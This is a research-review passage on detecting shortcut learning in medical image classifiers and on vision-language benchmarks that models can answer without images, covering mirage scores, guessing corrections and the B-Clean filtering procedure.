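*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out a problem with this approach. Training encourages a network to discard variation that doesn't matter for its task, so differences in how machines acquired the images may not form clusters in the embeddings, even if they cause errors. This objection applies to some networks, such as the ordinary ImageNet network in which information about compression faded in the deeper layers, but many encoders retain such information.

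Other methods assume that shortcuts are easier to learn than the real evidence, so they cluster examples by a model's behavior on them early in training. *Bias in the Shadows* (2026) reviews earlier methods that cluster heatmaps, or that remove one band of spatial frequencies at a time to see whether performance changes. *ShortcutProbe* (2025) searches a model's embeddings for features shared by examples with different answers. In principle, it can find a pattern of pixels that would be hard to describe as a category.

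Published success rates come mostly from shortcuts that researchers planted or already knew about. *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification* (2025) inserted a shortcut into one class of each dataset, and its method identified the affected classes and datasets 79% of the time. Within the affected datasets, it correctly identified 83% of the classes without a shortcut. The method would be useful for screening, but it missed about one in five planted shortcuts.

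*UNBOX* (2026) describes suspected cues in words, using only a model's output probabilities. One test used Waterbirds, a dataset in which the background usually matches the type of bird. After the researchers used the descriptions to correct a classifier, it was right 88.6% of the time on its worst combination of bird and background, which was competitive with methods that had access to the model's internals or its data. This figure measures how well the correction worked, so it is only indirect evidence that the descriptions were accurate.

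*CB-SLICE* (2026) recovered known groups of errors better than the methods it was compared with. But it works only with models that make their predictions from a list of named concepts, and for Waterbirds the researchers had included the background in that list. The method therefore had to pick the attribute responsible for the errors from the list, which is easier than finding one that nobody has thought of.

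Zhang et al. (2025) note in *GH-ESD* that most benchmarks for slice discovery use simplified correlations such as the one in Waterbirds. The water in those pictures is easy to see, but a scanner's noise pattern is invisible and has no everyday name, so methods that depend on words or named concepts will probably do worse on it.

An auditor can test for cues without identifying them first by training a network to predict something the inputs should not reveal, such as refried bean consumption in the knee X-ray study. The auditor matches the examples on every recorded attribute before training. If the network still succeeds, the list of attributes is probably incomplete.

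## Testing whether a trained model relies on a cue

An audit lists the cues a model could use. To test whether a trained model uses one, researchers change the cue and count how many answers change. The tests below run roughly from weakest to strongest. The weaker ones remove a whole input, including any real evidence in it, while the stronger ones change little besides the cue.

### Removing an input

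The simplest test is *ablation*, which removes one input and measures the accuracy lost:

cost of removing c = Acc(all inputs) − Acc(all inputs except c).

A large drop in performance shows that the model relied on something in that input, but not which part, or whether that part was a shortcut. Some of the drop may come from the test itself, because a blank image is unlike anything in the model's training data.

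A small drop in accuracy when the cue is removed is even harder to interpret. In the two-site example, the combined model's answer follows the scanner for every patient. Yet removing the scanner cue lowers accuracy only from 90% to 80%, because the model then uses the sign of disease.

Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, object to measuring a model's reliance on an input by how much accuracy drops when the input is removed. If a model misreads an image and gives a wrong answer, removing the image usually leaves the answer wrong, so accuracy doesn't drop even though the model used the image. The measure also fails when the task is to say whether a caption fits a picture. A model that correctly rejects a caption about a cat for a picture of a dog will probably reject it for a blank picture too, so accuracy again doesn't drop, even if the model carefully compared the caption with the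 original picture.

### When two inputs carry the same cue

Suppose a model receives the scanner's identity twice, as a metadata field and as a trace in the pixels. It has no other evidence, and it uses whichever of the two is available. With the patients from the two-site example, its accuracy would be:

| Inputs available | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Field and trace | 90% |
| Trace only | 90% |
| Field only | 90% |
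| Neither | 50% |

Removing either input alone does not lower the score, but removing both lowers it by 40 points. Someone who deleted only the field and saw no change would wrongly conclude that the model ignores the scanner.

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays. They divided the images into a three-by-three grid. Removing any one square barely changed the networks' performance, yet in most cases the networks performed almost as well with one square alone as with the full image.

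*Shapley values*, which come from game theory, deal with part of this problem. They average an input's contribution over every order in which the inputs could be added. If V is the accuracy with a given set of inputs, the field's value is

φ(field) = ½ [V(field, trace) − V(trace) + V(field) − V(neither)] = ½ (0 + 40) = 20 points.

The trace also gets 20 points, so neither looks useless. Hu, Li and Zhou (2022), in *SHAPE*, score whole inputs in this way, after dividing by the model's full accuracy. They also calculate how much two inputs cooperate:

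V(field, trace) − V(field) − V(trace) + V(neither) = 90 − 90 − 90 + 50 = −40 points.

A negative result means that the inputs duplicate each other, and a positive one that the model gains from having them together.

MM-SHAP applies Shapley values to the model's output instead of its accuracy, so it also works on wrong answers. It hides random combinations of words and image patches and estimates how much each one moves the output. Let Φ_T be the sum of these values for the words, ignoring plus and minus signs, and Φ_I the sum for the patches. The text's share is then

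T-SHAP = Φ_T / (Φ_T + Φ_I).

Earlier studies based on accuracy had disagreed about whether vision-language models depend more on text or on images. Parcalabescu and Frank found that the balance varies by model. CLIP was balanced, LXMERT leaned towards the image, and versions of ALBEF leaned towards the text. However, their method doesn't show which part of the image the model used, so a 60% share for the image could come from the lungs or from a marker in the corner. The method also still depends on inputs with pieces missing, which the model may handle oddly.

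### Shuffling and swapping

Shuffling avoids blank inputs by giving each case the text, image or field of another case. Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021), in *Perceptual Score*, define a score for this test:

P = (Acc(original) − Acc(shuffled)) / Z.

They suggest two choices for *Z*. One is the gap between perfect accuracy and the accuracy of always giving the most common answer, which helps compare tasks. The other is the model's own accuracy, which helps compare models on the same task.

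In the two-site example, shuffling the scanner reduces accuracy from 90% to 50%, so P is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 with the first choice and 0.4/0.9 = 0.44 with the second. Shuffling reveals far more of the reliance than ablation did, because the model can use the sign when the scanner is missing but is misled when the scanner is wrong. Shuffling the sign gives a score of zero, because it changes this model's probabilities but not its predicted classes. A test based on AUC would detect the model's use of the sign.

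Gat and colleagues applied the score to models that answer questions about pictures. The newer, more accurate models tended to depend less on the picture than older ones, so part of the apparent progress probably came from better use of the text.

A random shuffle often gives a case an input from another case with the same answer. Hu and colleagues point out that such swaps push accuracy in the opposite direction from swaps between cases with different answers, so the effects can partly cancel, and they therefore score the two kinds of swap separately. In the two-site example, accuracy stays at 90% if each patient gets the scanner of someone with the same diagnosis but falls to 10% if the other person has the opposite diagnosis, and a random shuffle averages the two results.

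Lotfinia and colleagues made the same comparison with two X-ray swaps. If an opposite-label swap changes the answer, that is strong evidence that the input controls it. But swapping a whole X-ray replaces the lungs along with the scanner trace and the markers, so even a good model should change its answer. Testing a particular cue requires swapping only that cue, as Chiu and colleagues did with the "Source" field.

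### Checking whether a model combines its inputs

Some tasks require a model to relate its inputs to each other. A model can seem to do this when it really just adds an opinion based on the text to an opinion based on the image. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, test for this with an *additive projection*. They run the model on every text *t* paired with every image *v*, including pairs that don't belong together, and replace its output for case *i* with

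f̂(tᵢ, vᵢ) = average of f(tᵢ, v) over all images + average of f(t, vᵢ) over all texts − average of f over all pairs.

This model is the closest to the original among all models that only add a text score to an image score. If it is just as accurate, the original gained no accuracy from combining the inputs in more complex ways.

On two question-answering benchmarks designed to require both inputs, the projection cut LXMERT's accuracy from 70.3% to 40.5% on one and from 60.3% to 41.0% on the other. Hessel and Lee also tried seven tasks that had not been balanced to require both inputs, such as judging the sentiment of a tweet with a picture. In six of them, the projection of the best model did essentially as well as the model. On one sentiment task, a model able to combine text and image beat a simple additive one by almost five points, but its projection kept nearly all of that gain, so the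 gain was weak evidence that the model was combining them.

The mismatched pairs also separate the effects of duplicated cues, because a field and a trace that always agree in real data will disagree in many of these pairs. This doesn't work for a model that uses the trace only when the field is missing, because every pair contains both.

Whether a model is additive doesn't determine whether it relies on a shortcut. The best predictor in the two-site example adds the log-odds from the scanner and the sign, so its additive projection would be identical to the predictor itself. The test can show that a model doesn't compare a question with a picture, but not whether the contribution from either one rests on proper evidence.

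### Matching the patients

If a model's score collapses on a matched test set, as the hip-fracture model's did at Mount Sinai, most of the score came from differences that the matching removed. However, matching covers only recorded variables, and the patients who can be matched may be harder to diagnose than the rest, which would also lower the score.

Matching can also help explain the result of *concept erasure*, a test in which researchers find the directions in a model's features that correspond to attributes such as age and sex, remove them, and retrain a simple disease classifier on what remains. If accuracy falls, the classifier may have been using age as a shortcut. But glaucoma and ageing both change the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, so removing age might also remove real signs of glaucoma.

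*Shortcut or Overlap?* (Sharma, 2026) separates these explanations by pairing each ill patient with a healthy one of similar age and, where possible, the same sex. Age and sex then no longer predict the disease, so erasing them should lower performance only if the erasure also removes real signs of disease. Sharma repeats the erasure on these pairs, measures the drop in performance, and subtracts the drop caused by erasing directions built from randomly reassigned ages and sexes.

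Erasure lowered AUC in all 12 combinations of model and disease, by up to 0.09. After matching, no remaining drop exceeded 0.005, the smallest that Sharma thinks the test can detect. Matching on age alone had left small but consistent drops for cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), which would have looked like real biology. They disappeared once the pairs also had the same sex.

When Sharma planted a moderate overlap between disease and age in one set of retinal features, the ordinary erasure cost rose from 0.022 to 0.081, but the cost after matching was only 0.004. The matched test could therefore miss a real overlap of that size. It also trains a new classifier on the matched pairs, so it evaluates the features rather than a classifier already in use.

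When only a model's scores are available, Sharma suggests checking whether the disease score rises with age among healthy patients, since a real link between age and disease can't explain a rise in that group. On PAPILA, a small glaucoma dataset with unusually young healthy controls, training one model further left its AUC unchanged but nearly doubled the correlation between age and score among healthy patients.

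### Hiding the relevant region

Another test covers the part of the image that contains the evidence. If the model still gives the right answer, it must be using something else. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) did this with 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest. They trained separate networks on full images, on images with the lungs blacked out, and on images showing only the lungs. They made each masked version twice, once with a mask that followed the outline of the lungs and once with a rectangular mask, which hides the outline and covers most of the heart.

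Networks trained on images with the rectangle blacked out still reached an AUC of at least 0.74 for each of five conditions. A model given only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-rays had AUCs between 0.60 and 0.77, and did worse than the image networks on every condition. Networks trained on full images did better on images without lungs than on images with only the lungs.

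Masking the lungs can leave some signs of disease visible, because fluid around the lungs may extend past their outline and the heart is not covered. The researchers therefore asked a radiology resident to read a sample of the masked images. Of 35 conditions present in images with the lungs masked, the resident found two, one of which was an enlarged heart. The networks were therefore mostly using something a radiologist would not recognise as disease.

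The poor results on images of the lungs alone are weaker evidence. A network trained on full X-rays has had no training on lungs surrounded by black, so the artificial edge may impair its performance. Performance recovered when the researchers let the visible area extend well past the lungs, but this could happen whether the network relied on cues outside the lungs or was impaired by the edge.

They also ran the test on Chákṣu, a collection of 1,345 eye photographs, by hiding or isolating the optic disc.

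| Images used for training and testing | AUC for glaucoma |
|---|---|
| Full photograph | 0.68 |
| Disc only | 0.78 |
| Disc only, rectangle | 0.64 |
| Disc hidden | 0.58 |
| Disc hidden, rectangle | 0.44 |

The model fails without the disc and does best with the disc alone, as one would hope of a sound model. But doctors diagnose glaucoma partly from the size of the cup, a hollow in the disc, relative to the disc. The size of the disc alone is not a sign of the disease. When Sourget and colleagues slightly enlarged the visible area in the glaucoma images only, the AUC of the disc-only network jumped to 1.0. The network had apparently learned that a larger disc means glaucoma.

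This network was trained only on masked images, where the black edge makes the disc's size very easy to measure, so a network trained on full photographs may rely on size less. Still, masking can't detect a shortcut inside the relevant region.

### Why heat maps are weak evidence

Heat maps have the same limitation, because they show where a cue is but not what it is. Sourget and colleagues' maps for the eye photographs highlighted the optic disc, which would have reassured a doctor, but the network might have been responding only to the disc's size.

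Saliency maps also often highlight the wrong location. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* tested Grad-CAM, a common saliency method, on 520 findings that radiologists had outlined. The hottest point fell inside the outline for 57.5% of findings with one network and 38.1% with another. Radiologists asked to mark a single point placed it inside the outline 88.8% of the time.

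The study also tested whether maps could help detect wrong diagnoses. At the training hospital, maps concentrated on the chest were about as common for false alarms as for correct findings. Adding this concentration to an error detector based on the model's confidence never raised its AUC meaningfully, and the results ruled out a gain above 0.011 at any site. For one network, more concentrated maps went with slightly more errors at the training hospital after accounting for confidence, but with fewer errors in Hanoi, so adding concentration made the detector worse in Hanoi.

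*Feature salience* (2026) suggests that maps can look convincing anyway because they tend to highlight whatever stands out visually, informative or not. A brain lesion often contrasts sharply with the tissue around it, so a map may mark the lesion even if the model's decision depends on something else.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested explanation methods on models they had shown to rely on planted cues. The methods failed when the user didn't already know what to look for, especially if the cue was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Heat maps also sometimes indicated a shortcut in models that had none. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) tries to improve on this by comparing maps statistically across many images instead of inspecting them one at a time. That may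 help find suspicious regions, but someone still has to alter the region and check whether the model's answer changes.

### Editing only the cue

The strongest test of whether a single prediction relies on a cue is to change only that cue. DeGrave and colleagues came close to this when they swapped laterality markers between X-rays and used random patches as a control. With image generators, researchers can now edit cues that can't be cut and pasted.

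Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *RoentMod*, added a single disease to normal chest X-rays and found that all four models they tested also raised their predictions for other diseases. Adding a lung mass raised the predictions of one of the models, Ark+, by 20 to 58 percentile points on every finding. The researchers conclude that the models use one disease as a shortcut for another, perhaps because sick patients often have several.

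That conclusion depends on the edit adding only what was requested, and the generator often added more. Two radiologists judged 93% of the edited images realistic, but an enlarged heart appeared in 92% of the images meant to show fluid in the lungs, and in 35% to 50% of the images for most other conditions, so a model that reports an enlarged heart in one of these images is correct. The generator may also make changes that people can't see but a network can detect.

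Tests that remove a cue can also be hard to interpret. In *PRISM* (2025), a classifier kept reporting medical devices after a generator had erased them from an X-ray. The researchers suspect it was inferring the devices from fluid around the lungs, which often accompanies them in the training data. A faint remnant of the devices in the image could produce the same result.

### Counterfactual Modality Attribution

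Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Modality Decides?*, combine editing with Shapley-style scores in a method called Counterfactual Modality Attribution (CMA). Generators search for small changes to the image and the text that together change the model's answer. The researchers then run the model on all four combinations of original and edited inputs. If *v* is the log-odds of the original answer with the listed inputs restored to their original form, the contributions are

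image = v(image) − v(neither)

text = v(text) − v(neither)

interaction = v(both) − v(image) − v(text) + v(neither).

The last formula is the same as the cooperation score in SHAPE, except that it uses a plausible edited case for comparison instead of a blank one. The method then compares the three contributions with those for a reference group of cases and flags unusual ones for a person to review. The edits show the reviewer what changed the answer.

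To test this, the researchers trained some classifiers to depend on only the image or only the text, and others to follow a planted shortcut, such as a small mark in the corner of digit images or a hospital label on chest X-rays from the OpenI collection. The table compares CMA with MM-SHAP and with InterSHAP, which measures interactions separately.

| Method | Correct input found, image-only classifier | Correct input found, text-only classifier | AUC for detecting shortcuts, digits | AUC for detecting shortcuts, X-rays |
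|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SHAP | 28% | 97% | 0.438 | 0.360 |
| InterSHAP | 100% | 100% | 0.985 | 1.000 |
| CMA | 100% | 100% | 0.987 | 1.000 |

MM-SHAP usually indicated reliance on the text even when the classifier had learned to use only the image, possibly because it ignores the signs of the values, so small random effects of many irrelevant words add up. CMA detected shortcuts no better than InterSHAP, but it could also locate them. Its edits overlapped with the planted image cues by 97% on the digits and 84% on the X-rays, measured as the shared area divided by the combined area.

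These are easy conditions. There were at most 15 test cases of each kind, and the planted cues appeared in only 2% to 6% of the data, so reliance on them was unusual by design. Hasić and colleagues acknowledge that a common shortcut can look typical. If a model takes nearly every diagnosis from the clinical note, one more such case won't stand out from the reference group. CMA would therefore probably miss the pattern Restrepo and colleagues found, in which the output follows the report. It is better suited to detecting a model that usually works as intended but occasionally relies on a stray mark.

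The size of the contributions can be informative even without a flag. On 47 skin cases from a medical journal, the text's share for Qwen3.8 Omni Flash rose from 30% with the shortest descriptions to 53% with the longest, in line with Buckley and colleagues' results.

### Changing how strongly a model encodes age

All these tests remove, swap or edit something, which is difficult for age because it affects the whole image and may be a legitimate risk factor. Brown and colleagues therefore intervene in training, using a method they call *shortcut testing*. They give the disease model a second output that predicts the patient's age. Training can reward the shared part of the network for helping this output, which strengthens the encoding of age, or penalise it, which weakens the encoding. For each dataset, they trained 125 models, with five random starts at each of 25 strengths of reward or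 penalty, and checked whether unfairness varied with how strongly the models encoded age.

They measured encoding by the error of an age prediction made from the finished model's features, and unfairness by how much the rates of correct detections and false alarms changed with age. If age is a shortcut, a larger age error should go with less unfairness, giving a negative correlation. For effusion, they found:

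| Training data | Average age gap between patients with and without effusion | Correlation between age error and unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | about 0 | 0.12 (not significant) |
| Original | 3.1 years | −0.22 |
| Skewed | 11.2 years | −0.67 |

The test thus found no shortcut where the researchers had removed the link between age and disease, and a strong one where they had exaggerated it. For the acne classifier, the correlation was −0.18 and not significant, despite an age gap of 18.6 years. This is close to the −0.22 that counted as a shortcut in the original effusion data, so a weak correlation is not strong evidence for or against a shortcut.

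The test is valid only if the training varies the encoding over a wide range and there are enough patients of each age to measure unfairness reliably. It shows whether a shortcut is present but not how much harm it does. It also tests a way of training models on a dataset, not one finished model.

### What it means that networks can recognise race

Gichoya and colleagues trained networks to predict patients' race from X-rays, which radiologists generally believe is impossible. The networks reached AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99, including at hospitals they had not trained on. A model given the patient's age, sex, diagnoses and build reached an AUC of only 0.65, so these factors don't explain the result. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that predictions of race from heart ultrasound were less accurate, relied on known confounders and transferred poorly between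 institutions, so the finding doesn't extend to every kind of image.

The researchers had trained these networks to recognise race, so the results show that race can be decoded from the images, not that a model relies on it. Still, leaving race out of the inputs can't guarantee that a model ignores it. The results also rule out the simplest tests of reliance, which cover or edit the cue. Nobody knows what to cover or edit, because the information was present in most parts of the image and in both coarse and fine detail.

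Brown and colleagues could still apply shortcut testing to models that detect an enlarged heart in CheXpert X-rays, and they found that race acted as a shortcut there. Models that encoded race more strongly had more unequal error rates for Black and white patients (correlation 0.47), and some models with weaker encoding were fairer without being less accurate.

Other evidence suggests that the effect is often small. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) describes earlier work in which single-disease X-ray models encoded race about as strongly as a network trained on ordinary photographs. The X-ray models should have encoded race more strongly if learning to detect the disease had taught them to use it. In the same line of work, differences in missed diagnoses between racial groups tended to disappear after researchers controlled for age, sex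 and the mix of diseases.

*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) compared 299 chest X-ray models at two hospitals and found no significant racial difference in AUC in any of them. But with the same cut-off for everyone, the false-alarm rate differed significantly by race in 259 models at one hospital and 140 at the other. The lack of a significant difference in AUC doesn't rule out a shortcut, because a cue that raises every score in one group, as with surgical ink on moles, can cause more false alarms without changing the ranking within that group. Differences in how ill the patients were, or in how doctors labelled their images, could produce the same pattern.

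One comparison in that study comes closer to an intervention. Some models used image encoders trained on reports that stated the patient's race, sex and age band, and others used encoders trained on reports without these details. The typical racial gap in false alarms was 10.2 percentage points with the details and 9.2 without, so most of the gap doesn't depend on race being stated in the encoder's training reports.

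## Benchmark questions answered without the image

The tests of reliance above mostly examine one model and one cue. A *partial-input test* applies the same idea to a whole benchmark. It measures how many questions a model still answers correctly without part of the input, such as the image or the question stem (the text before the answer options). If a model does well without the images, its ordinary score on that benchmark is weak evidence that it can interpret them.

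The problem is older than today's vision-language models. In visual question answering, a model answers questions about a picture. Early datasets for this task contained many questions that a model could answer from *language priors*, which are regularities in which answers go with which words. For example, a model that always says a banana is yellow will usually be right. According to *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), Goyal and colleagues responded by rebalancing the data in 2017, and Agrawal and colleagues built test sets in 2018 in which the usual answers differed from those in training. In 2024, Chen and colleagues found that models could still solve a substantial share of popular benchmarks without the images.

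Models can still answer many benchmark questions without the image. *MMGist* (2026) reports text-only accuracy of 66.7% on AI2D, a benchmark about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, which tests expert knowledge. According to the paper, the wording of a question or its options can make only one answer plausible, and some questions ask for facts that a language model has already learned.

### Questions about images that nobody sent

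In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 open-ended questions about images, such as what number is on a licence plate, and sent them to models with no image attached. The questions covered 20 categories, with ten in each. The researchers call a response a *mirage* when the model answers as though it had received the image, without expressing any doubt. GPT-5 judged the responses. The models tested, which included versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average.

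Adding a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most models. The models detected the missing image more often in their ordinary chat interfaces than in the developer interfaces used for the test, but adding a line stating that the message had one attachment made the mirages return.

The researchers also used that line in a separate test, where they asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose a missing chest X-ray, brain scan, heart tracing, pathology slide and skin photograph, 200 times each. Its diagnoses leaned heavily towards disease, including heart attacks and melanoma. Because the prompt falsely stated that there was an attachment, this test is better evidence of what the model invents than of how often it would invent diagnoses in normal use.

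Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, found similar rates on a larger scale. Across 19,004 samples from ten domains, 14 vision-language models gave confident answers without relevant visual evidence 57.3% to 75.0% of the time.

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace the behaviour to the training objective. They compare the best possible model that uses the image with the best possible one that ignores it. The difference in their average training loss is the information that the image adds about the answer once the question is known:

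I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V).

Suppose the wording of a yes-or-no question makes one answer 90% likely. The remaining uncertainty is 0.47 bits, so even a perfect reading of the image can reduce the loss by only that much, compared with 1 bit if both answers were equally likely. Training on predictable questions therefore provides only a weak signal for learning to use the image.

Every training example also includes an image, so training never teaches the model to point out that one is missing. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the model instead answers as if it had been given the image most likely to accompany such a question. People tend to save and publish medical images that show something noteworthy, which would explain the bias towards disease. Ahmed and colleagues prove their formula for the loss, but they assume that models generalise in this way.

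### The mirage score and its floor

Asadi and colleagues then ran existing benchmarks in *mirage mode*, asking each question with no image and without telling the model that it was missing. They define a benchmark's *mirage score* for a given model as

mirage score = accuracy without the images / accuracy with the images.

Without any images or video, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro kept on average 70% to 80% of their accuracy across six benchmarks. Three of the benchmarks were medical (VQA-RAD, MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM) and three were general (MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME). The average share kept on individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones reportedly at the upper end.

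The prompts for the multiple-choice benchmarks required the model to select exactly one answer, so a model that detected the missing image had no permitted way to report it. A high mirage score therefore doesn't show that the model believed it had seen an image.

Lucky guesses also raise the mirage score. VQA-RAD's 430 test questions have yes-or-no answers, so random guessing would get about half of them right. If a model has 80% accuracy with the images, guessing without them gives a mirage score of 0.5/0.8 = 62.5%. Even a model that was always right with the images would be expected to have a mirage score of at least 50%, unless it declined to answer. With five options, guessing gives a lower mirage score, but it is still 31% for a model with 65% accuracy with the images.

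*Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) corrects for this by subtracting the accuracy expected from guessing, *c*, from both figures:

corrected retention = (accuracy without the image − c) / (accuracy with it − c).

The correction can make a large difference. One small model had almost the same raw ratio on BLINK (0.83) and MathVerse (0.85). After the correction, the ratios were 0.27 and 0.66, so the model had mostly been guessing on BLINK but could work out many of the MathVerse answers from the text.

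Asadi and colleagues report enough figures to apply the same correction to three models on three of their benchmarks. They describe MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM as having five options per question (*c* = 20%) and MMMU-Pro as having four (*c* = 25%).

| Benchmark | Model | With images | Without images | Mirage score | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% |
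| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% | 25% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 64% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% | 45% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 73% | 57% |
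| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 55% | 35% |

The corrected figures are all lower but still range from a quarter to nearly two-thirds, so luck explains only part of the result. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate of the three models with the images and the least accurate without them on every benchmark. A single mirage score for a benchmark does not show this difference between models.

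The table also conflicts with one of the paper's main claims, that every model on every benchmark scored more without the images than it gained from adding them. On MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 points with them. On MedXpertQA-MM, it scored 37.9% and gained 39.9 points. The paper may have used different runs for its two analyses. Gains this large would be hard to explain if the models ignored the images, and Asadi and colleagues say they aren't claiming that models never use images or that every high score is invalid.

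Models can rarely guess the right answer by chance when a question has no answer options. *Same Reward, Different Skills* reports that Google's Gemma-3 kept about three-quarters of its accuracy on a set of such questions when it received no images, and InternVL3-9B kept about half. On a task designed to require locating things in the image, both models scored zero without the image.

A partial-input test can err in the other direction when a model declines to answer. In *Beyond Correct Answers* (2026), models had to choose between A and B. Without an image, GPT-4o mostly replied in some other form, which counted as wrong. Its score fell by 65.6 points, partly because of the format of its replies. Two models can depend on the image equally and still get different mirage scores if one guesses and the other declines.

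### A text-only model that beat radiologists

Without the image, a model that has never seen a benchmark's questions can rely only on general knowledge and clues in careless wording. To test how much more a model could learn from the text, Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions from the public training set of ReXVQA, with the images removed. The benchmark has about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on 160,000 chest X-ray studies. On the held-out test questions, this "super-guesser" outperformed all the leading multimodal models in the comparison and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%.

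The language model came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so its original training probably did not include the test questions. It must have learned patterns in how the benchmark phrases its questions and options. The result shows that a model trained on ReXVQA's public questions could reach the top of the ranking without learning anything about X-rays. It doesn't show that the other models or the radiologists used the same patterns. The comparison with radiologists is also uneven, since the super-guesser was trained on 100,000 questions of the same kind.

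Models may also have learned such patterns in their general training, because the benchmarks are public. Without images, Gemini 3 Pro scored higher on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM when the prompt named the dataset. The prompts used for the mirage scores named the dataset, so some of the accuracy without images may depend on that hint.

### What changes when a model is told to guess

Benchmark builders often look for questions that don't need the image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking for its best guess. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 was less accurate with this instruction than in mirage mode on all three benchmarks they tried. On MMMU-Pro, it did better in mirage mode in 23 subject categories, worse in five and equally well in two. If the instruction made no difference, a split this uneven would be very unlikely (p ≈ 0.001).

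Asadi and colleagues infer that the model reasons cautiously from the question when told to guess, but in mirage mode also draws on hidden patterns in the benchmark while describing an imaginary picture. This is possible, but the evidence comes from one model and one change of prompt, and they acknowledge that they haven't identified the mechanism. The sentence added to the prompt also asked the model to write a reason for its choice, which could itself have affected accuracy. Whatever the mechanism, a filter that asks a model to guess will miss some questions that the same model can answer without the image.

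### B-Clean and the problem of lucky guesses

Asadi and colleagues propose repairing existing benchmarks with a procedure called *B-Clean*, which they tried with three models. Each model in a comparison first answers every question in mirage mode. The researchers then delete every question that at least one model answered correctly and compare the models on the remaining questions, this time with the images.

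| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1, before and after | Gemini 2.5 Pro, before and after | Gemini 3 Pro, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5%, 15.4% | 63.5%, 22.1% | 68.8%, 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5%, 41.1% | 65.9%, 39.1% | 77.8%, 52.3% |
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0%, 67.1% | 68.0%, 68.2% | 81.0%, 72.8% |

The procedure removed about three-quarters of each benchmark, but it would also remove many questions from a benchmark whose text contained no clues to the answers. If three models guessed independently among five options, all three would be wrong on a given question with probability 0.8³ = 0.51, so B-Clean would keep 51% of the questions and delete 49% by chance. With four options, it would delete 58%.

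The models scored well above guessing without images, and the number of deleted questions helps check whether the text of certain questions gave the answer away. If it did, different models should tend to get the same questions right. Their deletions would then overlap, and fewer questions would be deleted than if each model's correct answers were scattered at random.

| Benchmark | Share deleted | Share expected if the successes were unrelated |
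|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 77% | 79% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 74% | 82% |
| MMMU-Pro | 75% | 85% |

On MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro, the models got the same questions right more often than they would by chance, so these benchmarks probably contain questions that several models can solve from the text. On MicroVQA, this happened barely more often than it would by chance. Models may therefore have answered many of the deleted MicroVQA questions through lucky guesses, or because the questions suited one particular model's tendencies.

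The scores after cleaning have the opposite problem of being too low. GPT-5.1 got 15.4% of the remaining MicroVQA questions right with the images, which is below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. (If some questions have fewer options, the gap is larger.) This can happen even if the images don't hurt the model, because B-Clean kept only questions that GPT-5.1 had answered wrongly from the text. Whenever GPT-5.1 can't interpret the image and gives the same answer again, it is certain to be wrong, whereas a model that wasn't used in the cleaning would sometimes guess right. B-Clean also keeps questions with an error in the answer key, because a model that knows the right answer is marked wrong.

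The cleaned scores are therefore useful at most for comparing the models that took part, as Asadi and colleagues say. Even those comparisons are uncertain, because the differences that changed the models' order on two of the three benchmarks were small. On MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro overtook GPT-5.1 by 1.1 points, or about five questions.

*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) found the same effect in a text-only benchmark of legal questions. A model tried to answer about 12,000 questions from the options alone, and the researchers dropped those it answered correctly too often. On the remaining questions, the model scored 20.4%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The benchmark therefore appears free of this shortcut for that model, but as the title suggests, another model may still be able to infer the answers from the options.

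That study offers a better way to separate lucky guesses from leakage. The model tried each question eight times, with the options in a different order each time. It was right all eight times on 1,419 questions, compared with about 0.2 expected from guessing, and never right on 3,517. Deleting only the questions a model consistently answers correctly would remove far fewer because of lucky guesses than deleting any question it gets right once.

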